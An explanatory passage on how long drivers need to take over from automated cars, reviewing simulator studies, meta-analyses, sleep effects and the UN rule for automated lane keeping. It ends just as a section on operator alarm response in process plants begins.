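On the 737 MAX, the pilots were the backup for an automatic function that acted wrongly. Some automated cars also make the driver the backup, but they let the driver stop watching the road. Under the classification of SAE International, an engineering standards body, a level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver monitors the road. A level 3 car also monitors the road, so the driver may read or watch a film but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safer state if the driver never responds.

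The driver's time budget is the interval between the car's request to take over and the situation it can't handle. In many experiments, the budget ends when the car would hit something blocking its lane. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that the most common choice is 7 seconds, which comes from a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues. It adds that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, which is also the period in the UN rule for automated motorway driving.

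### From the request to stable driving

The takeover request is usually a sound, a message on a display, a vibration, or a combination of these. The driver looks up, puts down anything they are holding, and moves their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. They also have to work out what the traffic is doing and decide whether to brake or steer. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which many of them define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

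The steps of a takeover take quite different amounts of time. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath put 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 in a motorway simulator with the automation set to 120 km/h. One group drove manually, one monitored the automation, one read articles on a tablet, and one played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to stop playing. The table shows when 90% of the highly distracted drivers had completed each step.

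| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Some drivers had therefore switched off the automation several seconds before they checked the mirror. A driver who hasn't looked may not know whether the next lane is free, though a glance doesn't prove that the driver has understood the traffic. The distracted drivers made these checks up to 5 seconds later than people driving manually in the same situation, but the manual drivers didn't check immediately either, so automation explains only part of the delay.

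Steering also takes time to settle. In the simulator study *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, the variability of drivers' steering kept changing until about 8 seconds after the takeover. Their skin conductance, a sign of stress or arousal, was still changing at 10 to 12 seconds. In the earlier experiments the study reviews, the request to take over came on average 6 seconds before the car reached its limit. A driver with that much warning could reach an obstacle before regaining steady control.

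As in the pedestrian example, the braking distance reduces the time the driver has to respond. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the car was travelling at 100 km/h and the driver received the takeover request 7 seconds (194 metres) before the obstacle. Hard braking at 0.7 g takes about 56 metres, which the car covers in 2 seconds at full speed, so a driver who wants to stop before the obstacle must start braking within 5 seconds of the request.

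A quick first input doesn't always mean a safe takeover. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) note that in several experiments with short time budgets or high mental workload, drivers responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, published between 2000 and 2018. They collected 520 averages, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across all the studies, and fitted a statistical model that used both kinds of information. The paired comparisons are the best evidence of cause because the researchers changed one factor and held the others constant, but some include only four or five studies.

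The mean takeover time across all 520 results was 2.72 seconds. The individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall average combines very different situations.

The model better separates the effects of each factor. Its baseline is an urgent situation in a car at automation level 3 or above, with an audible request to take over and no other road users to consider. The driver is doing a visual task without holding a device. The table shows the predicted mean takeover time when one factor changes from this baseline.

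| Change from the baseline | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 car | 1.62 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| Device held in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, so the effects multiply. For a driver who is holding a device in a situation of low urgency, the prediction is

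$$T = 2.15 \times e^{0.231 + 0.466} \approx 4.3 \text{ seconds}$$

In the paired comparisons, handheld devices had an even larger effect, adding 1.33 seconds, while visual tasks that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. The difference is probably physical, since other work by Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display could be safer.

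The type of alert also matters, mainly because drivers can miss a purely visual one. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. Practice also had a strong effect, with drivers responding 1 second faster the second time they had to take over.

The studies showed no consistent effect of age, even though several compared drivers in their twenties with drivers around 70. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) reports an average difference of only 0.10 seconds. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may also be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to. In a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average and younger ones took 3.61, but Körber and colleagues found no significant difference in 2016.

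A newer review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), covers 100 articles and identifies 23 factors that affect takeover time. It also concludes that no single takeover time fits all situations. It does not recalculate the size of each effect, so Zhang and colleagues' figures remain a useful baseline.

### Drivers use the time they are given

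Drivers take back control more slowly when they have more time to do so. In the paired comparisons, the mean takeover time was 1.35 seconds longer with a large time budget than with a small one. Zhang and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Heikki Summala's distinction between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. With time to spare, drivers check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over.

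The longest mean takeover time in the meta-analysis was 19.8 seconds, from a study in which Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers partly choose when to take over, so an experiment without time pressure can't show how quickly the same people would respond in an emergency.

Several researchers have tested more than one time budget in a single experiment. The figures in the table come from Gold and colleagues (2013), Clark and Feng (2017), Dogan and colleagues (2021), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024), as collected in the preprint of a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025).

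| Experiment | Speed | Time budgets | Mean takeover times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s |
| Clark and Feng | 72 km/h | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s |
| Dogan | 110 km/h | 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s |
| Huang and Pitts | 97 km/h | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s |
| Shahini | 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s |
| Wu | 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s |

Wu and colleagues tested the widest range of time budgets in the table. When they raised the budget from 3 to 15 seconds, drivers took only about one second longer to take over, so the average time left after the takeover rose from 0.9 to 11.9 seconds. They recommended a budget of 15 seconds.

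Part of the increase in takeover time may come from how researchers calculate the averages. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers who never react don't count towards the mean, and that no takeover time can be longer than the time to the collision. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was about 12% above the median. If the times are lognormal, this implies a log standard deviation of

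$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln 1.123} \approx 0.48$$

Suppose drivers have this spread and a mean of 2.72 seconds, and respond no faster when they have less time. With a 3-second budget, about a third of them would crash before responding, and the others would average 2.0 seconds. With a 7-second budget, nearly all would respond before the collision, and they would average 2.6 seconds. The mean would rise by 0.6 seconds even though no driver had changed behaviour. Interpreting a low mean from a short budget therefore also requires knowing how many drivers crashed or failed to respond.

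This could explain some of the increase between very short budgets and moderate ones, but it can't explain the 20-second average in the countdown experiment, where drivers clearly took their time.

Huang and Pitts warned that when the budget is very long, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Researchers also disagree about what the budget should achieve. Wan and Wu tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Yin and Pan asked older people about their experience and found that these participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

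### The slowest responses

Collisions come mostly from the few drivers who respond much later than average. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to increase the spread as well, so the slowest drivers' takeover times rise by more than the mean does.

Few of these experiments report upper percentiles, but a lognormal distribution with the published mean and standard deviation gives a rough estimate. The table shows these estimates for two conditions from Körber and colleagues, one from Li and colleagues, and the 60-second countdown.

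| Condition | Mean | Standard deviation | Estimated 95th percentile | Estimated 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers, no task, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s | 4.4 s | 5.6 s |
| Young drivers on the phone, dense traffic | 3.66 s | 1.24 s | 6.0 s | 7.5 s |
| Older drivers reading, low urgency | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | 7.8 s | 10.3 s |
| 60-second countdown | 19.8 s | 9.3 s | 37 s | 51 s |

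From the first row to the second, the mean rises by 1.1 seconds and the 99th percentile by 1.8 seconds. Körber and colleagues gave their drivers 7 seconds before they would reach the obstacle. By this estimate, more than 1% of drivers on the phone in dense traffic would not have touched the controls in that time.

More drivers respond too late when the time needed for braking is counted. If takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.48, about 1.4% of drivers take more than 7 seconds. But a driver at 100 km/h has to start braking within 5 seconds to stop before the obstacle, and about 7% take longer than that. Some of these drivers could still avoid the obstacle by changing lanes, and braking late would still reduce the impact speed.

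These calculations don't estimate crash risk. Zhang and colleagues say their data can't support conclusions about how likely crashes are or what time budget is safe, because a crash may involve an extreme case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

### What simulators leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. According to Martens and Zhang, only three of the 129 studies took place on roads and two on test tracks. Drivers may feel less need to hurry in a simulator because a crash there hurts nobody. Zhang and colleagues think simulators show the direction of an effect more reliably than the exact number of seconds.

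Other features of the experiments probably make drivers faster than they would be on the road. Volunteers know that a request is coming, and drivers who could anticipate it responded about half a second sooner. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so they often had practice. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, each driver took over nine times, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, whereas an owner of an automated car might drive for weeks between urgent requests.

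Volunteers also know how the automation will behave. Kuehn and colleagues told their drivers that the car would recognise every situation it couldn't handle and warn them in time. The simulated car would also brake hard by itself to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, as long as the driver left the automation on. Waiting to take over was therefore fairly safe, so some of the longer times may reflect trust in the car more than an inability to respond.

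Drivers appear to respond faster in real cars. Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and found that the mean time for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But manufacturers generally use trained test drivers who watch the road, so these figures don't reliably predict how quickly an ordinary owner would respond while watching a film.

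Real cars may also give much less warning than simulators. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane. Even the fastest mean takeover time in the meta-analysis, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow, so a driver in either car would have had to notice the problem without waiting for the request.

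A short session, such as a five-minute drive, is also unlikely to reveal the effect of boredom. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared supervising an automated drive with driving manually, in people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. Those supervising felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and fell asleep involuntarily more often.

Tiredness seems to make takeovers worse even when drivers respond in time. When Feldhütter and colleagues gave drivers 5 seconds to take over, tired drivers braked harder, followed worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. With more warning, tired drivers may do much better. *Tiredness and level 3 –automated driving*, from the German insurers' accident research body (UDV), reports that 12 to 15 seconds is enough for most drivers after a long automated drive. The UDV still considers level 3 drives of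 more than 15 minutes unsafe if the driver has nothing else to do.

### Drivers who fall asleep

Level 3 cars require the driver to stay available, but people have slept in cars that require even more attention. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, mention Tesla Autopilot users who napped illicitly on real roads. Future level 4 cars may let drivers sleep, because the car can stay safe without them if they don't wake up in time.

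Sleep inertia is the grogginess people feel just after waking. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, studied 31 drivers in a simulator and confirmed from their brain activity that they were asleep. Fifteen seconds after waking, the drivers made more errors in taking over than they had when alert. Their lane keeping was very poor for the first 3 minutes, and their speed was less steady for at least 10 minutes.

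For *Strategic naps in automated driving*, Tomzig and colleagues tested 24 people who had slept very little the night before. The car woke them after 20, 40 or 60 minutes, and they had 30 seconds to take over by pressing a button. Takeover times increased with the length of the nap, but driving errors did not. Drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep, while the increase in takeover time was clearest after light sleep, so takeover time alone would not have shown when drivers were most prone to errors.

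After waking from deeper sleep, the drivers had faster heart rates, which would normally suggest alertness, but their brain activity still resembled sleep. Tomzig and colleagues think the stress of having to take over may explain the faster heart rates. A car that monitored only heart rate might therefore classify a groggy driver as ready to take over.

Without time pressure, people take minutes to resume driving. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, let nine people take over when they felt ready after a nap. Over 33 drives, the average was 1.5 minutes and the longest about 3.5 minutes. These drivers could have taken over faster, but the poor lane keeping that Wörle and colleagues measured suggests that much of the delay is useful.

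heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car* reports that researchers at the Fraunhofer institute where Diederichs and colleagues carried out their study found that a relaxed driver with closed eyes is ready to take over after about 10 seconds, while a sleeping driver needs at least two minutes. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 3 kilometres in two minutes. No sensor on the car can detect things that far along a road, so the car could request a takeover that early only for something known in advance, such as its exit from the motorway.

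### Adapting the time budget to the driver

A fixed budget has to suit both an alert driver and a tired one with a tablet. Many researchers therefore want the car to estimate how long this driver will need in this situation, then issue the request early enough. Liang and colleagues write the budget as

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

The buffer is the time left for the driver to brake or steer after taking control, with some allowance for comfort and for errors in the prediction. In the experiments their review covers, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the mean takeover time. One experiment in the review tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that met the researchers' limit on collisions.

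Liang and colleagues tested the idea of a buffer with 57 drivers in their simulator. The drivers did a memory task until the takeover request came, then had to change lanes to avoid a collision ahead. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. Drivers with 5 or 6 seconds left after taking over performed best and were the most satisfied.

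That result is weaker evidence for a 5-second buffer than it appears. Every driver had the same 7-second budget, so those with 5 or 6 seconds left were the ones who had taken over in 1 or 2 seconds. They may have performed better because they were more skilled or because the traffic was easier. To test whether the buffer itself helped, researchers would have to vary the budget among drivers who respond equally fast.

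The absence of crashes is also weak evidence, since 513 takeovers without a crash are consistent with a true crash rate as high as about 1 in 170. The real uncertainty is larger, because nine takeovers by one person provide less information than nine by different people.

The drivers also said how much time they would have preferred. From their answers, Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. This rule's average error in matching the drivers' preferences was 13% smaller than that of the fixed 7 seconds. But the rule came from the same drivers' answers, and none of them experienced an adjusted budget. A closer match to drivers' preferences also may not mean fewer crashes.

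At the point where the buffer changes, the rule gives a slower driver less time than a faster one. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A smooth formula would avoid this. In Liang and colleagues' data, drivers preferred a time budget of roughly 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time, and a rule based on that formula would always give a slower driver more time.

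Under the adaptive two-part rule, the buffer matters more than the predicted takeover time. A fixed budget of 10 seconds would give drivers at least as much time as the rule does whenever their predicted takeover time is 4.7 seconds or less, and 4.7 seconds is well above the average. The adaptive rule would mainly help drivers whom the car can identify as unusually slow. For other drivers, it would mostly shorten the warning, which might reduce the number of requests that seem premature.

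The buffer also allows for errors in predicting how long a driver will take to respond. At 100 km/h, hard braking uses up about 2 seconds of it, so with a 6.35-second buffer the driver could take 4.3 seconds longer than predicted and still stop in time. The prediction therefore doesn't have to be precise for most drivers, but it does have to identify the few who are asleep or otherwise far from ready.

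In their review, Liang and colleagues rate the driver's physical readiness and visual attention as the most consistently validated inputs for that prediction. A camera could check, for example, whether the driver is holding something and whether they are looking at the road. Information about the traffic and the car makes predictions more robust. Liang and colleagues treat heart rate and other bodily signals as optional, because they are noisy and vary with the situation.

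They also call for direct comparisons between complex prediction models and simpler ones, and for tests in new settings. A model that works well in one simulator may only be able to predict how long drivers take with that simulator's tasks and time budget. On the road, its errors could be largest for the rare drivers who most need extra time. Tomzig and colleagues want future monitoring systems to assess how deeply a driver has slept. Their study measured this with scalp electrodes, which few drivers would accept in an ordinary car.

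Even a perfect prediction doesn't help if the car detects the hazard too late. At 130 km/h, a 10-second budget requires the car to recognise a problem 360 metres ahead. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles to give more warning. But if another car suddenly cuts in, there may be only a second or two to respond. Liang and colleagues accept that an adaptive budget is not designed for such cases, in which the car must either request a takeover immediately or take evasive action itself.

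## The UN rule for cars that drive themselves on motorways

Adaptive time budgets are still experimental. The main international rule for level 3 cars normally gives every driver at least ten seconds to respond, and requires the car to handle anything that needs a faster response.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed for long periods without driver input. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. The best-known systems approved under it are Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot L3.

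The first version took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. An amendment in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the rule's versions. Germany had proposed both changes in September 2020. Most delegations that commented supported them, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that Switzerland opposed the higher speed.

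### What the car does and when

The car's duties depend on how much warning it has.

| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Request a takeover early enough that it could still stop before the event if the driver never responded |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | Request a takeover as soon as it detects the event |
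| Failure that affects the automation | Request a takeover immediately |
| Imminent collision | Brake or swerve by itself |

After a takeover request, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it shouldn't stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the road. The request combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and the car switches off any film or game on its own screen. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include a vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure such as a loss of power or braking.

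The regulation defines a collision as imminent once braking at less than 5 m/s² (about half a g) can no longer prevent it. With a stationary obstacle ahead, a car reaches that point 1.7 seconds before impact at 60 km/h and 3.6 seconds before impact at 130 km/h. The car must then brake as hard as necessary. It may swerve into another lane only if that is at least as safe as braking.

The introduction to the regulation says that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed requirements allow exceptions. The car may delay handing over control until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger. It may also weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. Airbus's collision-avoidance autopilot, by contrast, lets pilots take over whenever they want.

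### Ten seconds at motorway speeds

The table shows how far a car travels if it holds its speed for ten seconds after the request and then brakes at 4 m/s², the strongest braking it should normally aim for in a minimum risk manoeuvre. The last row gives the shortest forward sensor range the regulation allows.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
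| Distance needed to stop | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance | 201 m | 524 m |
| Time from request to standstill | 14 s | 19 s |
| Minimum sensor range | 46 m | 150 m |

A car with the minimum sensor range can't give ten seconds' warning of an obstacle in its lane. At 130 km/h, it would reach an obstacle 150 metres away in 4.2 seconds. The car would need a range of more than half a kilometre to detect the obstacle early enough for the full sequence.

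The regulation instead bases the sensor range on the car's ability to stop by itself. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres of that range, or about half a second, for the sensors and brakes to respond. Even a driver who fully expects to brake takes longer than that to respond. The car, not the driver, is therefore expected to prevent a collision with a fallen load or a stationary car.

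The car can more easily give the driver ten seconds' notice of a planned event, such as a motorway exit, because it can use a map. At 130 km/h, it would have to request a takeover at least 524 metres before the exit, or somewhat later if it slowed down while waiting for the driver.

The regulation gives no reason for the United Nations' choice of ten seconds and cites no study of takeover times. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists drafts that Germany and two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, submitted to the working group in January 2019, along with a paper on takeover requests that the driver initiates. The working group's papers may show how it arrived at ten seconds.

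Ten seconds is reasonable for drivers who are awake. If takeover times have the mean and spread estimated from the simulator studies, only about 1 driver in 600 would need more than ten seconds to touch the controls, though more drivers would need over ten seconds to check their mirrors.

Ten seconds is also the minimum wait before the car begins stopping, and the regulation sets no maximum. The driver can still take over while the car is braking, which adds nine seconds at 130 km/h. A driver who responds after 12 seconds is therefore late under the regulation, but the car will be slowing down under control.

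### Stopping without the driver

Stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous, especially at night or just beyond a bend. The regulation requires the car to choose the stopping place that most reduces risk in the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder or the slowest lane. A car whose system is approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, while one with a slower system may stop in its own lane.

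The car turns on its hazard lights when the manoeuvre starts and switches to the indicator while changing lanes. It normally waits at least three seconds before beginning a lane change.

A lane change also depends on how quickly the driver behind responds, and the regulation accepts smaller gaps in a minimum risk manoeuvre than in ordinary driving. The gap needed as the car starts to cross the line is

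$$d = v_{\text{rel}}B + \frac{v_{\text{rel}}^2}{2A} + vC$$

where $v$ is the automated car's speed and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how much faster the approaching car is travelling. $B$ is the time before the approaching car has to start braking, $A$ is how hard it may have to brake, and $C$ is the time gap that must remain between the two cars.

Suppose the automated car is doing 80 km/h and a car behind in the next lane is doing 110 km/h. For an ordinary lane change, $B$ is 0.4 seconds if the driver behind has been able to see the sideways movement for at least a second. $A$ is 3 m/s² and $C$ is one second, so the gap must be at least 37 metres. In a minimum risk manoeuvre towards a slower lane, $B$ can be zero if the indicator has also been on for three seconds. $A$ rises to 3.7 m/s² and $C$ falls to half a second, so 20 metres is enough. The smaller gap makes it easier to leave a fast lane, but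 the driver behind must brake sooner and harder.

Once the car has stopped, it may not move off again without manual input. The driver must also restart the car before using the automation again, which should discourage people from relying on the automatic stop to ignore requests.

### Checking that the driver is available

The ten seconds are useful only if the driver is there to take over. The car must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt.

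The car must also monitor whether the driver is able to respond. The regulation lists suitable signs, such as blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. At least two signs must have separately confirmed in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise, the car gives a distinctive warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it asks the driver to take over.

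Under these limits, if a driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed both signs, the car could take 30 seconds to detect it, warn for 15 seconds, and then wait the minimum ten seconds before starting to stop. A car at 130 km/h covers almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. Manufacturers can use shorter periods. The car must keep driving safely throughout, so the delay matters most if a severe failure happens during it.

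The signs show that a driver is present and awake, but not that they are ready to drive. Someone absorbed in a phone call can still blink and move normally. The car can switch off a film on its own screen, but it can't make the driver put down a phone, and handheld devices delayed takeovers more than most other distractions in the simulator studies.

When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the car must make a second check before handing over. It must confirm that the driver is looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or facing towards the driving task. A driver can also end the automation by steering or braking firmly enough with a hand on the wheel. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function and stays on after the handover.

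### The careful driver as a benchmark

The United Nations also uses human response time to judge the car's own driving. An automated car must avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and its overall risk must be no higher than that of a car with a competent and careful driver. An annex to the regulation describes two models of such a driver to help regulators decide which collisions are preventable. The models cover another car cutting in, a car ahead leaving the lane and revealing an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly.

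In the first model, the driver notices a cut-in once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, since cars often wander by less than that. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g. The 1.15 seconds before braking starts is shorter than the 1.5 seconds estimated for drivers facing a real surprise, so the model represents an attentive driver.

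These models are only guidance. For ordinary cut-ins, the regulation has a binding formula based on time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by their closing speed. The car must avoid the collision if

$$\text{time to collision} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the remaining 0.35 seconds leaves time for the system to react and the brakes to build up. The measurement starts when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The formula applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

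Suppose an automated car is doing 100 km/h when a car doing 70 km/h cuts in, moving sideways at a steady 1 metre per second. The closing speed is 8.33 metres per second, so the formula gives 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. If the actual gap is 9 metres when the tyre reaches the 30-centimetre point, the automated car must avoid the collision.

The careful driver in the first model would not avoid the collision if the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide. The driver starts braking 0.38 seconds after that point, and the cars get 3.1 metres closer before then. They get another 4.5 metres closer while the braking force builds up, and the driver would need a further 2.4 metres to match the other car's speed. That adds up to 10.1 metres, but only 9 are available, so the driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 15 km/h. In this example, the formula is stricter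 than the first model.

The second model in *UN Regulation No. 157* assumes a driver who anticipates trouble. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes its basis as the Fuzzy Safety Model, in which the driver brakes gently early on to avoid braking harshly later. The driver first checks whether the other car is likely to enter the lane before the two cars have passed each other. The model then grades the danger from 0 to 1 by comparing the gap with the distances needed for comfortable braking (4 m/s²) and hard braking (6 m/s²). The driver brakes after a delay of 0.75 seconds, and brakes harder when the danger is greater.

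In the same cut-in, the second driver recognises the danger as soon as the other car starts to move sideways, and starts to brake 0.75 seconds later. The driver in the first model takes about twice as long, because the other car first has to drift 0.375 metres and the driver then has to judge the risk. When the second driver starts to brake, the gap is still 12.3 metres. Comfortable braking uses about 10 metres of that, so the cars don't collide.

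The same cut-in is therefore unpreventable under one model and preventable under the other, and manufacturers and regulators can use either model as guidance. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) raises the related problem that the outcome can depend on which numbers testers use to describe a scenario. The size of this effect varies with the scenario type, the driver model and the pass criteria.

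*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticises a similar formula in draft European rules because it ignores how fast the other vehicle is moving sideways. A car that tracked this movement could recognise many cut-ins well before a tyre was 30 centimetres over the line. In the example, the other car has been moving sideways for 1.15 seconds when it reaches that point, and the gap has shrunk by almost 10 metres. The UN rule separately requires the car to anticipate vehicles cutting in, but doesn't specify how early.

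According to the same analysis, if the other vehicle cuts in very close, braking may not be enough and the car may have to steer away. The UN formula doesn't cover this case either, although the 2023 version of the rule allows suitably equipped cars to swerve across a lane marking in an emergency.

A human benchmark may also be too low for a machine that monitors the road continuously and can start braking in a fraction of a second. The regulation acknowledges that automated cars may prevent some collisions that a careful driver could not, and it requires them to avoid any collision they safely can. But a manufacturer that bases its tests on the first model would not learn whether its car meets this higher standard.

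It is also unclear how to measure whether a car is as safe overall as a careful driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the comparison could use accident statistics, traffic violations or changes in traffic flow. A car might do better than a careful driver on one of these measures and worse on another.

### Amendments and the newer UN rules

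The United Nations announced further amendments to the regulation in October 2023, June 2024, June 2025 and January 2026, so some details of the 2023 text may have changed. GlobalAutoRegs reports that another supplement went forward for a vote in June 2026, as part of work to adapt existing vehicle rules to automated driving.

Countries can also add their own steps. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, separately lists vehicles that count as self-driving in Britain.

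A larger change came on 24 June 2026, when the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, Regulation No. 185, falls under the same treaty as the lane-keeping rule and was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

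The new rules cover both cars that need a person to take over on request and cars that don't, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company Autocrypt. A car of the first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, it must bring itself to a safe state, as under the lane-keeping rule. Autocrypt mentions no fixed response period like that rule's ten seconds, and says the new rules set safety goals instead of prescribing particular technologies.

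Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers will therefore still have to decide how quickly such a driver responds.

### Whether a car should depend on a takeover

Some drivers will be asleep or distracted however much time they have to take over. One could conclude that a car should never depend on a takeover, and that manufacturers should not sell automation until it can bring the car to safety without the driver.

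The reply is that the lane-keeping rule already requires most of this. The car must handle emergencies itself, keep driving during a takeover request, and stop if nobody responds. If 1 in 600 of a million takeover requests went unanswered, cars would make about 1,700 automatic stops, none of which would have to end in a crash. The driver is needed mainly to continue the journey, for example through roadworks that the automation can't handle.

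This reply is convincing when the car can reach a hard shoulder. It is weaker when the car has to stop in a lane with fast traffic behind it, because an attentive driver could have avoided the stop. A slow response then adds risk, even though the car has done everything the regulation requires.

The system still depends most clearly on the driver after a severe failure. If the power supply or the brakes fail, the regulation allows for the system no longer meeting its normal requirements. The system must then aim to hand control safely to the driver, who may have been watching a film a second earlier. A driver may not be able to do much with failed brakes, so backup brakes, steering and power would help more than a longer warning. A manufacturer that fits these backups, and can show that the car reliably finds a safe place to stop, has much less reason to require a driver.

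## Operator response to alarms in process plants

An operator who gets an alarm in a refinery or chemical plant often has ten minutes or more to respond, while a driver may have ten seconds to take over an automated car. But the operator can easily use up that time working out what is wrong, walking to a valve and waiting for the plant to react.

Engineers start from the process safety time. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) reports that IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, defines this as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety system does not act. Some of this time passes before the alarm sounds. Then the operator has to respond, a valve or pump has to move, and the plant takes time to settle. A reactor, for example, stays hot for a while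 after heating stops.

The usual names for these intervals are confusing. *Alarm Response Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines the term as the delay before the alarm sounds. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines that term as the time from the alarm to the moment when action is required, which is the time available to the operator rather than the time the operator takes.

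### An overfilling tank

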